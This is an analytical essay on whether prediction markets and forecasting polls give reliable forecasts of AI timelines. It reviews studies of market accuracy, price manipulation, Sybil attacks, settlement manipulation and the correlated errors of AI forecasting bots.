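Kalshi supplied the records for Crane and Strumpf's study and has an interest in the result. Anyone can check the prices, but outsiders would presumably need Kalshi's cooperation to check the findings about individual traders. The study is a working paper from October 2026, and no independent reply seems to have appeared yet.

According to the paper, Kalshi's price closely followed those of Polymarket and the Betfair betting exchange, so it's impossible to tell which market set the price first. Polymarket's presidential market was more than ten times the size of Kalshi's. A heavy trader on Kalshi could have corrected the newcomers' errors by copying a bigger market's price, which is much easier than knowing who would win.

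Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) describes an earlier, less favorable study of the same election, in which Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined more than 2,500 political markets. They found that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. Much of that gap arose because the larger exchanges also listed trivia, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word. After allowing for this, Kalshi and Polymarket were about equally accurate, but PredictIt was still ahead despite its cap. The combined price of a Harris and a Trump contract should be $1, but it differed from that on 62 of the last 65 days.

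A Kalshi spokesman told DL News that the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets". One fair objection is that counting markets as right or wrong treats a 51% forecast the same as a 99% one. That weakens the ranking of the exchanges, but it doesn't explain the inconsistent prices.

Larger trades don't always mean better prices. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes across 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, and measured whether prices were too close to 50% or too extreme. A score of 1 means neither, and a higher score means too close to 50%. In Kalshi's political markets, trades of a single contract scored 1.19 and trades of more than 100 contracts scored 1.74. If big traders were correcting the price, the larger trades should have scored closer to 1. The pattern was not reliable on Polymarket, and Le doesn't claim to know its cause.

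### How much money is there on AI questions?

Election markets are far larger than any market about AI. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counts $8.5 billion of trading on the 2024 US elections and $2.7 billion on the 2026 midterms. The 2028 elections have already drawn about $3.1 billion.

A Polymarket contract on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI before 2027 had drawn $78,000 from 504 traders by mid-2026, according to Struct's trade-tracking page, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. That is about a forty-thousandth of the money on 2028. Only about $9,000 was available for a new trader to trade against. An earlier version of the contract, for 2025, drew $358,000 and 1,000 traders before it closed, Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* shows. Both contracts drew more than the average House district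 on Kalshi but less than the average Senate race there, which drew about $530,000. They also depend on what OpenAI announces, which could differ from whether AGI exists.

Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a listing from April 2026, shows $2.29 million and about 6,250 traders across all of Polymarket's contracts tagged as AI. Money goes mainly to questions that settle soon. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million at one point in 2026. On Kalshi, contracts on the cost of renting AI chips drew $4.4 million up to late July 2026, according to figures from the research firm Allium in Fortune (2026). Two days before closing, those contracts' prices were still typically about 10% away from the final figure.

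A typical market on Manifold, a play-money site, has about 12 traders besides the person who opened it. The recent boom in trading won't necessarily help these markets. Trading on Kalshi and Polymarket doubled between May and July 2026, but mostly because of sports, according to *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026).

It isn't clear how much a market's small size affects its accuracy on its own. Polymarket's published Brier scores improve from 0.09 for markets with under $10,000 of trading to 0.02 for those above $1 million. But popular markets may simply ask easier questions, and Clinton and Huang found no advantage for busier markets after controlling for event type. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026), a study of live Kalshi prices, also concludes that the amount of money available to trade doesn't determine efficiency by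 itself. It matters more whether anyone with better information has a reason to trade, and on long-range questions that reason is weak.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a trader knows that the true chance of an event is 20%, and the contract costs 30 cents. Betting against it costs 70 cents and pays back 80 cents on average, a return of 14%. If the contract settles in a year, that is an excellent investment. If it settles in ten years, the return is only about 1.3% a year, and the trader would do better with a government bond.

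More generally, let *q* be the true probability, *r* the yearly return available elsewhere and *T* the number of years to wait. A trader who plans to hold the contract until it settles buys "yes" only if it costs less than *q*/(1 + *r*)^*T*, and bets against it only if the price is above

1 − (1 − *q*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*

Between those two prices, even somebody who knows the right answer has no reason to correct a wrong one. With *q* at 20% and a return of 4% elsewhere, the range widens quickly:

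| Years until the contract settles | Prices that an informed trader would leave alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 to 23 cents |
| 5 | 16 to 34 cents |
| 10 | 14 to 46 cents |
| 20 | 9 to 63 cents |

A wave of newcomers could therefore move a 20-year contract from 20 cents to 60 without giving an informed trader a reason to bet against them and wait. An exchange that paid interest on the stakes would narrow the range. The trader could also sell early, but would need other people to bring the price back down first. On questions about powerful AI, some people have less reason to buy "yes" at any price because they doubt that money will be worth as much after it arrives.

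Le's data suggest the same thing. Across all subjects, the timidity score rose from 0.99 in the last hour of trading to 1.32 more than a month before settlement. At 1.32, events priced at 20 cents happen only about 14% of the time, if prices have no other bias. We would expect this if informed traders tended to avoid distant contracts, but other explanations are possible. Contracts more than a month from settlement may also behave differently from those 20 years out.

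### A bias that trading created

*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found a case where traders introduced an error and other traders didn't remove it. The study covered 6,150 Manifold markets in which 1,660 users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The average final price was 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the markets resolved "yes". Markets that other users opened about outside events were off by 0.9 points. The difference was largest where the outcome was uncertain, with personal markets priced at 50% resolving "yes" about 39% of the time.

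Nearly all of the personal markets (95%) opened at the site's default price of 50%, so the people who opened them weren't responsible for the starting price. The overpricing appeared within a day, as others traded. Those traders lowered the price of markets on outside events by an average of 4.5 points in the first day, towards the rate at which such events usually happen. They lowered the price of markets on people's own goals by only 0.8 points, even though just 44% of the goals came true. Markets about unwanted events, such as falling ill, weren't overpriced.

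In markets about personal goals, orders from the person whose goal was being forecast supplied 38% of the price's total movement towards the right answer, and nearly half of that contribution came on the final day. People who opened markets about outside events supplied only 9% in theirs. Experienced traders did better than others on outside events but not on other people's goals.

These were play-money markets with a median of nine outside traders, who had little to gain from researching a stranger's gym habits. A real-money market might have removed the bias. But Manifold's near-perfect calibration on outside events shows that a small crowd can do well without real stakes. The personal markets lacked information because the one person who had it often traded late or not at all.

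Questions about what an AI company will do next are similar. Outsiders see its announced plans, while employees know whether the work is on schedule. Drew reports that companies are rushing to stop their staff from betting with confidential information. They have good reasons, but this keeps out the traders best placed to correct the price. A question about whether general AI will exist in 2040 may have no such insiders.

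## Can a coordinated group push a forecast and keep it there?

A group that wants governments to treat powerful AI as imminent, or as a distant fantasy, may well be trying to mislead people, unlike traders who overrate a stranger's chances of finishing a thesis. It can accept losses on its bets if officials believe the price. Whether it succeeds depends on how quickly other people push back and how much money each side must spend to continue.

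### Why manipulation might correct itself

When someone deliberately pushes a price to the wrong level, anyone who knows better can profit. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that this makes manipulators useful. In his Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators*, he called prediction market prices "especially incorruptible" and said wealthy manipulators with legislative agendas would be good for markets on climate change.

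*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) uses a version of Kyle's model, in which informed traders profit from people who trade for other reasons. It adds a manipulator who wants the price to be close to a private target. The other traders don't know the target, but if they expect it to be five points too high on average, they correct for that when they interpret orders, so the average push doesn't move the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading works like random orders. It increases the profit available to informed traders, which gives them more reason to trade, and the price can become more accurate.

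Other traders can correct a manipulated forecast only if they guess the manipulator's aims correctly on average, and if some people can find out the truth for less than they would earn by trading on it. The second condition is doubtful for a question about AI in 2040, and even people who know the forecast is wrong may not want to lock up their money until then.

### Pushes that faded

In an early experiment, reported in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) bet $500 or $1,000 on a racehorse, cancelled the bet, and compared that horse with another that had started at similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew in slightly more money from other people, but the net effect was close to zero. Some bettors seem to have treated the bets as information and others didn't, and their reactions roughly offset each other. Because Camerer cancelled his bets, none of his money stayed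 in the pool, so the experiment tested only whether other people follow a manipulator's lead.

Laboratory markets give a cleaner test because the experimenter knows the right answer. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) summarises a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in which an asset would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one of the two amounts it wouldn't pay, and the other half knew the second, so together they had the answer. In some sessions, the experimenters paid certain traders extra if the median price was high. The other traders knew that these traders wanted to push the price up and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

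In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who couldn't trade and had to guess the asset's value from the market. Manipulators earned more when more observers guessed what the manipulators wanted. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

In both experiments the manipulators had to bear their own trading losses. Deck and colleagues removed that restraint by giving each manipulator plenty of money and the right answer, and paying them only according to how much the observers bet on the wrong one. The ordinary traders each had a private clue that was right two times out of three. When manipulators were trading, the average price was almost uncorrelated (0.02) with the best estimate from all the clues combined, and inexperienced observers tended to bet on the wrong answer. The manipulators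 made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active.

Deck and colleagues ran a single session with four manipulators who took turns, and deliberately designed it in the manipulators' favor. The result suggests that the earlier, reassuring findings depended on manipulators who minded losing money. The manipulators took part in 57% of the trades but made only 22% of the offers to buy or sell, so the balance of outstanding offers still gave a clue to the answer. The most successful observers used that clue, but people who read a price in a newspaper don't see the offers.

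Prices in real election markets have mostly recovered quickly from attacks. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) covers attacks from three periods. On 15 October 2004, one investor's sales on the online exchange TradeSports cut the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes, but the price recovered within an hour. The investor had put in about $20,000 and would have lost more than a tenth of it by buying the contracts straight back. If the aim was publicity, the attack was cheap, because the *Wall Street Journal* covered it and a full-page advertisement there would have cost $200,000.

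Rhode and Strumpf studied New York's election betting markets of 1880 to 1944, where party operatives bet openly and newspapers carried accusations of manipulation on about 2% of the days with published odds. After an alleged attack in a presidential race, the odds usually returned to near their earlier range within about two days. When the researchers added races for governor and mayor, the odds were still somewhat high five days after alleged Democratic attacks, which suggests that local races were easier to move. They couldn't check which accusations were true.

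In 2000, an experimenter tried to move prices in the Iowa Electronic Markets' presidential markets with 11 planned trades, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to decide which side to back. The trades came to $3,116, about 2% of the total volume. On average, half of the effect on the price disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. Iowa ran two presidential markets that depended on the same vote count. When the experimenter attacked only one, the other barely moved, so traders apparently didn't mistake the orders for news. When he attacked both at once, as somebody with inside information might, the effect lasted about a day.

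### A push that lasted two months

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a much larger test on Manifold. More than half of the average push remained after 60 days.

Between December 2023 and April 2024, researchers selected 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold, covering politics, wars, sport, the economy and AI. For each market, they chose at random, with equal probability, whether to buy "yes" until the price rose by five points, buy "no" until it fell by five points, or do nothing. They excluded markets that had fewer than ten traders, had opened in the past week, would close within 30 days, or were closely related to one already chosen. They also excluded markets where a five-point move would cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play currency, worth $2 as a donation to charity. They recorded prices every hour from the day before each trade until 30 days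 after it, and once more at 60 days.

Immediately after the trades, the markets that the trades had pushed up were 10 points above those they had pushed down. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had undone a quarter of the push in the first week but only 44% of it in two months. By day 60, 46 of the markets had settled, so the push could no longer affect their prices. In the rest, the gap was 5.9 points.

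Some markets recovered faster than others. The table shows how much of the push traders had undone after one week.

| Feature of the market | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| A matching question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| An above-average number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Above-average total volume | 31% | 19% |
| An above-average number of comments | 31% | 16% |

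"Above-average" here means at or above the median. Only the first difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, but all five are in the same direction. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, people had undone only 37% of the push after a week.

Rasooly and Rozzi use a simulation to explain why a push can last. It has 11 traders, whose beliefs run evenly from 0% to 100%, and an outsider who pushes the price from 50% to 55%. The traders bet against the outsider, but each has limited money and dislikes risk, so they stop when they have undone about 40% of the push. The price doesn't return all the way to 50% because, when people disagree this much, the outsider is in effect one more trader with an opinion. If the traders also treat the price as evidence and revise their beliefs towards it, they undo even less. If they all start at 50%, the price is much harder to move.

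A push is likely to last on questions about the arrival of powerful AI because people disagree widely and few have strong independent grounds for an estimate, so many will learn from the price. Traders also have a reason to follow an unexplained jump, since it could come from someone inside an AI company. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets that would settle after 2025 because such markets are less typical of other platforms. They acknowledge that very long-run markets may be relatively easy to manipulate, so their results may understate the risk for forecasts of general AI.

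The result for markets with a Metaculus equivalent is encouraging because traders can check the price against an outside estimate. But this check works only while the outside estimate is sound. Manifold's market on general AI copies a Metaculus question, so a group could try to move both, and the Iowa experiment suggests that moving two linked forecasts together is more convincing than moving one.

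Play money might explain the slow recovery, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment when Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Between December 2024 and February 2025 they pushed 110 markets up or down by four points, at an average cost of $15.72 each. Manifold then closed these markets, which left six days of prices for the full sample. The markets they had pushed up stayed higher than those they had pushed down on all six days, although the gap shrank substantially from its initial eight points. Recovery looked somewhat faster than with play money, but among markets with recent trading it was similar (43% of the push, against 51% with play money).

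Rasooly and Rozzi think they understated the danger of manipulation, because they made only one trade in each market and a real manipulator could trade again. They also suspect that their price changes lasted because the new prices looked plausible. In an informal test of a much larger change, a blogger spent play money worth about $2 to move a busy Manifold market from 4% to 95%. Other traders returned it to 4% within 40 minutes.

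### What it costs to push, and to push back

The *logarithmic market scoring rule*, which Hanson designed, lets us calculate the cost of a push exactly. It describes an automated dealer who always offers to trade and raises the price of "yes" as people buy it. If the dealer has sold *q* more "yes" contracts than "no" contracts, the price is

*p* = e^(*q*/*b*) / (1 + e^(*q*/*b*))

The person who sets up the market chooses *b*, and a larger *b* makes the price harder to move. Somebody who buys "yes" pays the resulting increase in *b* ln(1 + e^(*q*/*b*)). Since 1 − *p* equals 1/(1 + e^(*q*/*b*)), moving the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ costs

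*b* ln((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁))

Moving a price from 10% to 30% costs *b* ln(0.9/0.7), or about 0.25*b*, and gets the manipulator about 1.35*b* contracts. If 10% was the right probability, those contracts pay out 0.135*b* on average, and the expected loss is about 0.12*b*. The next table gives the figures for *b* = $10,000, both for the manipulator and for someone who moves the price back.

| | Manipulator, 10% to 30% | Corrector, 30% to 10% |
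|---|---|---|
| Buys | 13,499 "yes" contracts | 13,499 "no" contracts |
| Pays | $2,513 | $10,986 |
| Average payout if 10% is right | $1,350 | $12,149 |
| Average result | loses $1,163 | gains $1,163 |

The last row illustrates Hanson's theory, since the manipulator's expected loss is the corrector's expected gain. But the corrector has to put up more than four times as much money as the manipulator, because "no" contracts are expensive when an event is unlikely. The corrector's expected return is 10.6%, or only about 1% a year if the market takes ten years to settle.

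Small pushes are far cheaper. Moving the same price from 10% to 15% costs $572, with an expected loss of $109. A trader correcting the price would have to stake $4,055 for an expected gain of $109, a return of 2.7%, and might reasonably decide not to. This may be another reason Rasooly and Rozzi's five-point pushes lasted.

Holding a price costs more than moving it once. If correctors returned the price to 10% every day and the manipulator pushed it back to 30% every day for a month, the manipulator would pay about $75,000 and expect to lose $35,000 of it. The correctors would have to stake about $330,000, and though they would expect to profit, they might run out of cash first. An organisation that spends heavily on lobbying could treat $35,000 as a modest publicity budget.

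Exchanges such as Polymarket don't use this dealer. Traders there post offers to buy and sell, so the cost of moving the price depends on how many offers are waiting. In early 2026 a widely read newsletter quoted a Polymarket price on whether Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion. Someone calculated from the waiting offers that about $370 would move it from 90% to 75%, which corresponds to a *b* of only about $2,000. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that such snapshots exaggerate how easy manipulation is. The commenter estimated that $500 would briefly push a Kalshi price on a Mars colony by 2050 up to 85%, but that keeping it there for more than a few hours would probably cost millions.

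That objection is fair, but it holds only if people turn up to correct the price. It is also less reassuring if someone only needs the price to be wrong when a journalist or an official looks at it.

### Whales

In autumn 2024, a French trader bet $45 million on Polymarket that Donald Trump would win, which temporarily raised Trump's odds. The economist Rajiv Sethi told the *Wall Street Journal* that manipulation likely explained the site's high price for Trump. Crane and Strumpf recount that Sethi withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader had been identified and was known to be seeking a profit.

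A large trader seeking profit on a bad estimate would have moved the price just as much, even though Trump's victory made this bet look shrewd. The motive matters mainly for what happens next, because a trader seeking profit stops buying when the price reaches their estimate, while a manipulator may keep buying.

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) studied whales in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* using an agent-based model, a simulation in which many artificial traders follow simple rules. The model had 100 well-informed bettors and one whale, who always believed that the chance of an election result was ten percentage points higher than it was. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. The well-informed bettors made larger profits while the whale was active, as Hanson's theory would suggest.

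When the price has settled, the model gives a simple rule:

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's own error

A trader with 40% of the money and an error of ten points therefore shifts the price by four points. A manipulator could push it further by trading on a larger error. By the same rule, a trader with 40% of the money who trades as if a 10% event had a 60% chance would move the price to 30%. On an AI contract that has drawn $78,000 in total, 40% of the money is only about $31,000.

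The rule also assumes that the other bettors are right on average because they keep getting new, unbiased evidence about the state of the election, but nobody gets evidence like that about AI in 2040.

Smart and colleagues then let the bettors herd, which in this model means shifting their own estimates towards the market price. They gave the whale 30% of the money. Mild or moderate herding made little difference to how fast the price recovered. When bettors relied entirely on the price, it recovered more slowly and swung back and forth. Stubborn bettors, who change their estimates slowly when new information arrives, also prolonged the error.

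### Polls, where a push is free

A group can push the forecast in a poll without spending money on each push, as it would have to in a market. Under Metaculus's weighting, 60 accounts that agree with each other can take control of a yes-or-no question with 1,900 forecasters, if no regulars return at the same time. The only penalty is a bad score on accounts the group may not care about.

Nobody earns money by correcting a poll. Suppose 60 coordinated accounts have just gained half the weight in a crowd of 1,900. If 60 regulars reaffirm their forecasts, the group's share falls to about a quarter. The group can then resubmit its forecasts with a few clicks per account. If the regulars don't notice, the group's effect on the forecast can last for years on a long-range question, where old forecasts are slow to expire.

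One person can also pose as many, which computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*. A scoring system is *sybil-proof* if nobody can increase their winnings by splitting into several accounts. Nicolas Lambert and colleagues designed a betting pool with this property. Each person stakes some money on a forecast and receives

stake × (1 + own score − average score)

where the average gives people weight in proportion to their stakes. Take Alex, Bailey and Cedar, who forecast 80%, 60% and 20% and stake $10 each, and use 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. If the event happens, their scores are 0.96, 0.84 and 0.36, and the average is 0.72. Alex gets back $12.40. If Alex opens a second account and puts $5 in each, each account gets $6.20, so the total is still $12.40.

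This holds only if participants stake their own money. If the site instead credited every new account with a free $10 stake, as a free-entry contest in effect does, Alex's two accounts would win $3.60 between them, compared with $2.40 for one account.

A sybil-proof score protects the payouts but not the forecast itself. When Alex splits the $10 between two accounts, the plain average of the forecasts rises from 53% to 60% and the median from 60% to 70%, because both count every account equally. An average weighted by stakes would stay at 53%. So a manipulator who cares only about the published forecast can move it by opening extra accounts, without losing any payout, unless the site weights forecasts by stake.

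A site can forbid second accounts and look for signs that one person controls several, such as shared devices or identical forecasts arriving within minutes of each other. A regulated exchange that checks its customers' identities can enforce this rule better than a site that asks only for an email address. But these measures don't stop 60 real people with one account each from coordinating, and that is a small number for an online movement. Their forecasts would look much like those of people who had all read the same alarming article.

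The April 2022 influx to Metaculus shows how hard it can be to tell a coordinated group from an uncoordinated crowd. If alarmed posts did send the newcomers there, they arrived the way a campaign's recruits would. The public head counts would look the same whether the newcomers had agreed to move the date or were just following others.

### Changing the answer

Someone who has bet on a market can also try to influence how it settles. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid out if the price of Bitcoin rose over a five-minute window. The contract was small compared with the Bitcoin market, but its payout depended on the price at a single moment, so a trader could buy the contract and then push Bitcoin's price up just before the window closed.

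Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found strong signs of manipulation. On Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, net buying or selling in the ten seconds before each close rose by about 50% after the launch. In windows that were close to even, about a quarter of the resulting price movement disappeared within another ten seconds, whereas the effect of real news would have lasted. The researchers classed the tenth of windows with the most unusual last-second trading as manipulated. In those windows, a side that traders had given a 90–100% chance lost 34% of the time when the late push ran against it, compared with 1% of the time for such favorites in normal windows.

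About 820 accounts, out of 243,000, made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and roughly broke even in the others. Dai and colleagues identified these accounts by their profits, so they can't prove what any particular trader intended. The evidence grew stronger in August, when Polymarket began settling the contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds, which cut the effect of a ten-second push to a sixth of what it had been. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made about $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Their profits would probably have fallen anyway, since the researchers had chosen them for their past profits, but hardly by that much.

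A contract that depends on one reading of a number is open to manipulation if a trader can move that number. For example, a company could sway a market on whose AI model tops a public ranking on a certain day if it could submit a specially tuned model just before the deadline. A less precise question has a different weakness, because someone must decide whether the criteria were met. At Polymarket, holders of a digital token vote on disputed outcomes, so anyone with enough tokens could in principle sway the result.

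A few people control the answer to some AI questions. Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI depends on a statement that OpenAI can choose to make or withhold. Chakraborty and Das model markets where some traders can directly affect the event in *Trading On A Rigged Game*. They point out that opening such a market may change how those traders behave in the process that decides the outcome.

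The incentive to change an outcome depends on how much money a trader could win. Nobody is likely to bring forward an announcement about AGI for a share of the $9,000 available in that contract. An employee who can shift a model's release date by a few days has more to gain, since traders have bet far more on OpenAI's models. An employee who only knows the date would normally make the price more accurate by trading on it, at the expense of whoever takes the other side. But one who can also change the date could bet on a delay and then cause it, and the price would look like an accurate forecast.

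## What changes when the newcomers are AI systems?

A campaign would have to recruit about 60 people to take control of a Metaculus question with 1,900 forecasters, but one programmer can run 60 AI forecasters. AI systems now forecast well enough that a site has good reasons to want them, but a large number of them can make a crowd's forecast worse even if nobody is trying to manipulate it.

### How good are AI forecasters?

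Metaculus compares a team of ten Pros, people it hires for their excellent records on the site, with a team of ten of the best AI forecasting bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the Pros won by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so this is a statistical tie. A year earlier the Pros had won by 20 points.

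| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the Pros gave 70% to an event that happened, bots that lost by 20 points gave it about 57%, and bots that lost by 0.26 points gave it 69.8%.

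Metaculus described the method in its report on the spring 2026 season, when 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. The Pros answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots couldn't see. Metaculus picked the ten bots by their scores on the questions that the Pros didn't answer, so a bot couldn't make the team through luck on the shared questions. It then combined each team's forecasts into one. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins, so the overall scores were nearly even.

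Individual Pros still have a small lead over bots. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, although bots took four of the top ten places, up from one in spring.

The Metaculus Cup puts people and bots in the same contest, with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026 an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In October, AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that AI systems had finished first and second. No AI had won before. Luck matters a lot over fifty questions, but these results fit the team comparison.

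A third, more contentious comparison came in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a tie on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single round of forecasting in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, because the Pros and the bots answered the same questions at the same time.

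### When a hundred bots count as two

Accurate bots can harm an aggregate if they tend to be wrong together. Suppose *k* forecasters are each typically wrong by *σ*, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The expected squared error of their average is

*σ*² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*

For independent forecasters it is just *σ*² divided by their number, so the group is worth this many of them:

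*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of *ρ* = 0.5, 100 bots are equivalent to 100/50.5, or about 2, independent forecasters. Another 900 bots would barely change this number, because it can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

The harm comes from counting those 100 bots as 100 separate opinions. Suppose people and bots are equally accurate, each typically off by ten years when forecasting a date. The correlation between errors is 0.1 for any two people, 0.5 for any two bots, and zero for a person and a bot. The site gives every forecast equal weight in its average.

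| Crowd | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 100 people | 3.3 years |
| 100 people and 10 bots | 3.1 years |
| 100 people and 100 bots | 3.9 years |
| 100 people and 1,000 bots | 6.4 years |

Adding ten bots improves the forecast, but adding a thousand nearly doubles its error, even though no bot is a worse forecaster than the average person. If the site instead gave the bots a combined 18% of the total weight, the error would be 3.0 years with either 100 or 1,000 bots.

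Recency weighting would make the problem worse, because a program can resubmit its forecast every day and most people don't.

Bots also make it harder to separate the composition effect from the updating effect. Metaculus lets bot makers switch to a newer model mid-season. The account stays the same, so a calculation that follows the original accounts would count any resulting shift as updating, even though a different model made the new forecasts. If many bots use the same company's models, one release could shift all their forecasts in the same week.

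### How similar are their errors?

The highest published correlation between AI models' forecasting errors comes from Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. For people, he cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research. At 0.77, three models provide as much information as about 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of models would provide more than 1.3 forecasters' worth.

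That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all the models face the same outcome. If two forecasters predicted a set of coin tosses, and their answers scattered around 50%, typically by 20 points, for unrelated reasons, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86, because both answers are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. The models were also old and had no internet access.

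Exam questions avoid this problem because each has several wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies made them. Exams test knowledge more than forecasting, but the finding suggests that better models won't necessarily bring more independent opinions.

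In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, tested teams drawn from five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus bot tournament. They tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among the models, and the best team used four of them. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the remaining models could replace it almost perfectly. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the others'. The sample is small and the paper gives no margins of error, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

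The bots that people enter rely heavily on one company's models. Metaculus surveyed the makers of its spring 2026 bots. Excluding Metaculus's own bots, the ten best-placed makers who replied all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. The best open-source bot, which came 11th, included Grok because its forecasts differ from those of other models.

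Larger teams of bots haven't done better than small ones, either. In spring the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. This is roughly what a correlation of 0.5 would produce, since four bots are then worth 1.6 independent forecasters and ten are worth only 1.8. Teams of more than ten did worse. In summer the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, against −0.26 for the top ten. The extra bots were weaker, but if their errors had been unrelated, most would have cancelled out. The size of the drop suggests that weak bots tend to be wrong in the same direction.

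Combining forecasts from several AI models can improve accuracy. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 questions from Manifold. He used the earlier questions to train two formulas for weighting the models, and both were more accurate on the later questions than any individual model. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), letting models discuss a question improved accuracy when the models were different, but not when they were copies of the same one.

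### What the platforms allow

Metaculus excludes bots from an aggregate unless it is labeled "Include Bots", so its headline date for general AI is officially a forecast by human accounts.

Prediction markets have no equivalent setting, because a price can't leave out some of the trades that produced it. Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold all let programs trade through a public interface. Bots' share of trading is hard to estimate because public prices and volumes don't show which orders came from programs. In Crane and Strumpf's Kalshi data, the small group of heavy traders who supplied most of the volume before the 2024 election each made at least 150 trades a day, so software probably placed many of those trades. But much trading software doesn't forecast anything, and may just offer to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it.

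Bots that make similar forecasts do less damage in a market than in an equally weighted poll, because a hundred bots sharing one operator's money have no more influence than a single bot with the same sum. Other traders can also bet against the bots if they all make the same mistake, though few will do so on long-range questions.

### People who ask a chatbot

A rule about bot accounts doesn't affect a person who asks a chatbot for a probability and types in the answer. The account looks ordinary, and the person may have done nothing wrong. Pros can use AI as well, so the contest between Pros and bots partly compares two ways of using AI.

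Consulting a chatbot can make each person's forecast more accurate but the crowd's average less accurate. Each of the 100 people in the table is typically wrong by 10 years. If they all consult a chatbot that is also typically wrong by 10 years, for reasons unrelated to theirs, and move halfway towards its date, each person's typical error falls to 7.1 years because the two errors partly cancel. But everyone now shares half of the chatbot's error, so the typical error of the crowd's average rises from 3.3 years to 5.3.

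In this example, the chatbot improves the crowd's forecast if its typical error is below about 5.7 years. Current AI systems may well beat the average person by a similar margin on questions that settle within a few months, but nobody can yet say whether they do so on the date of general AI.

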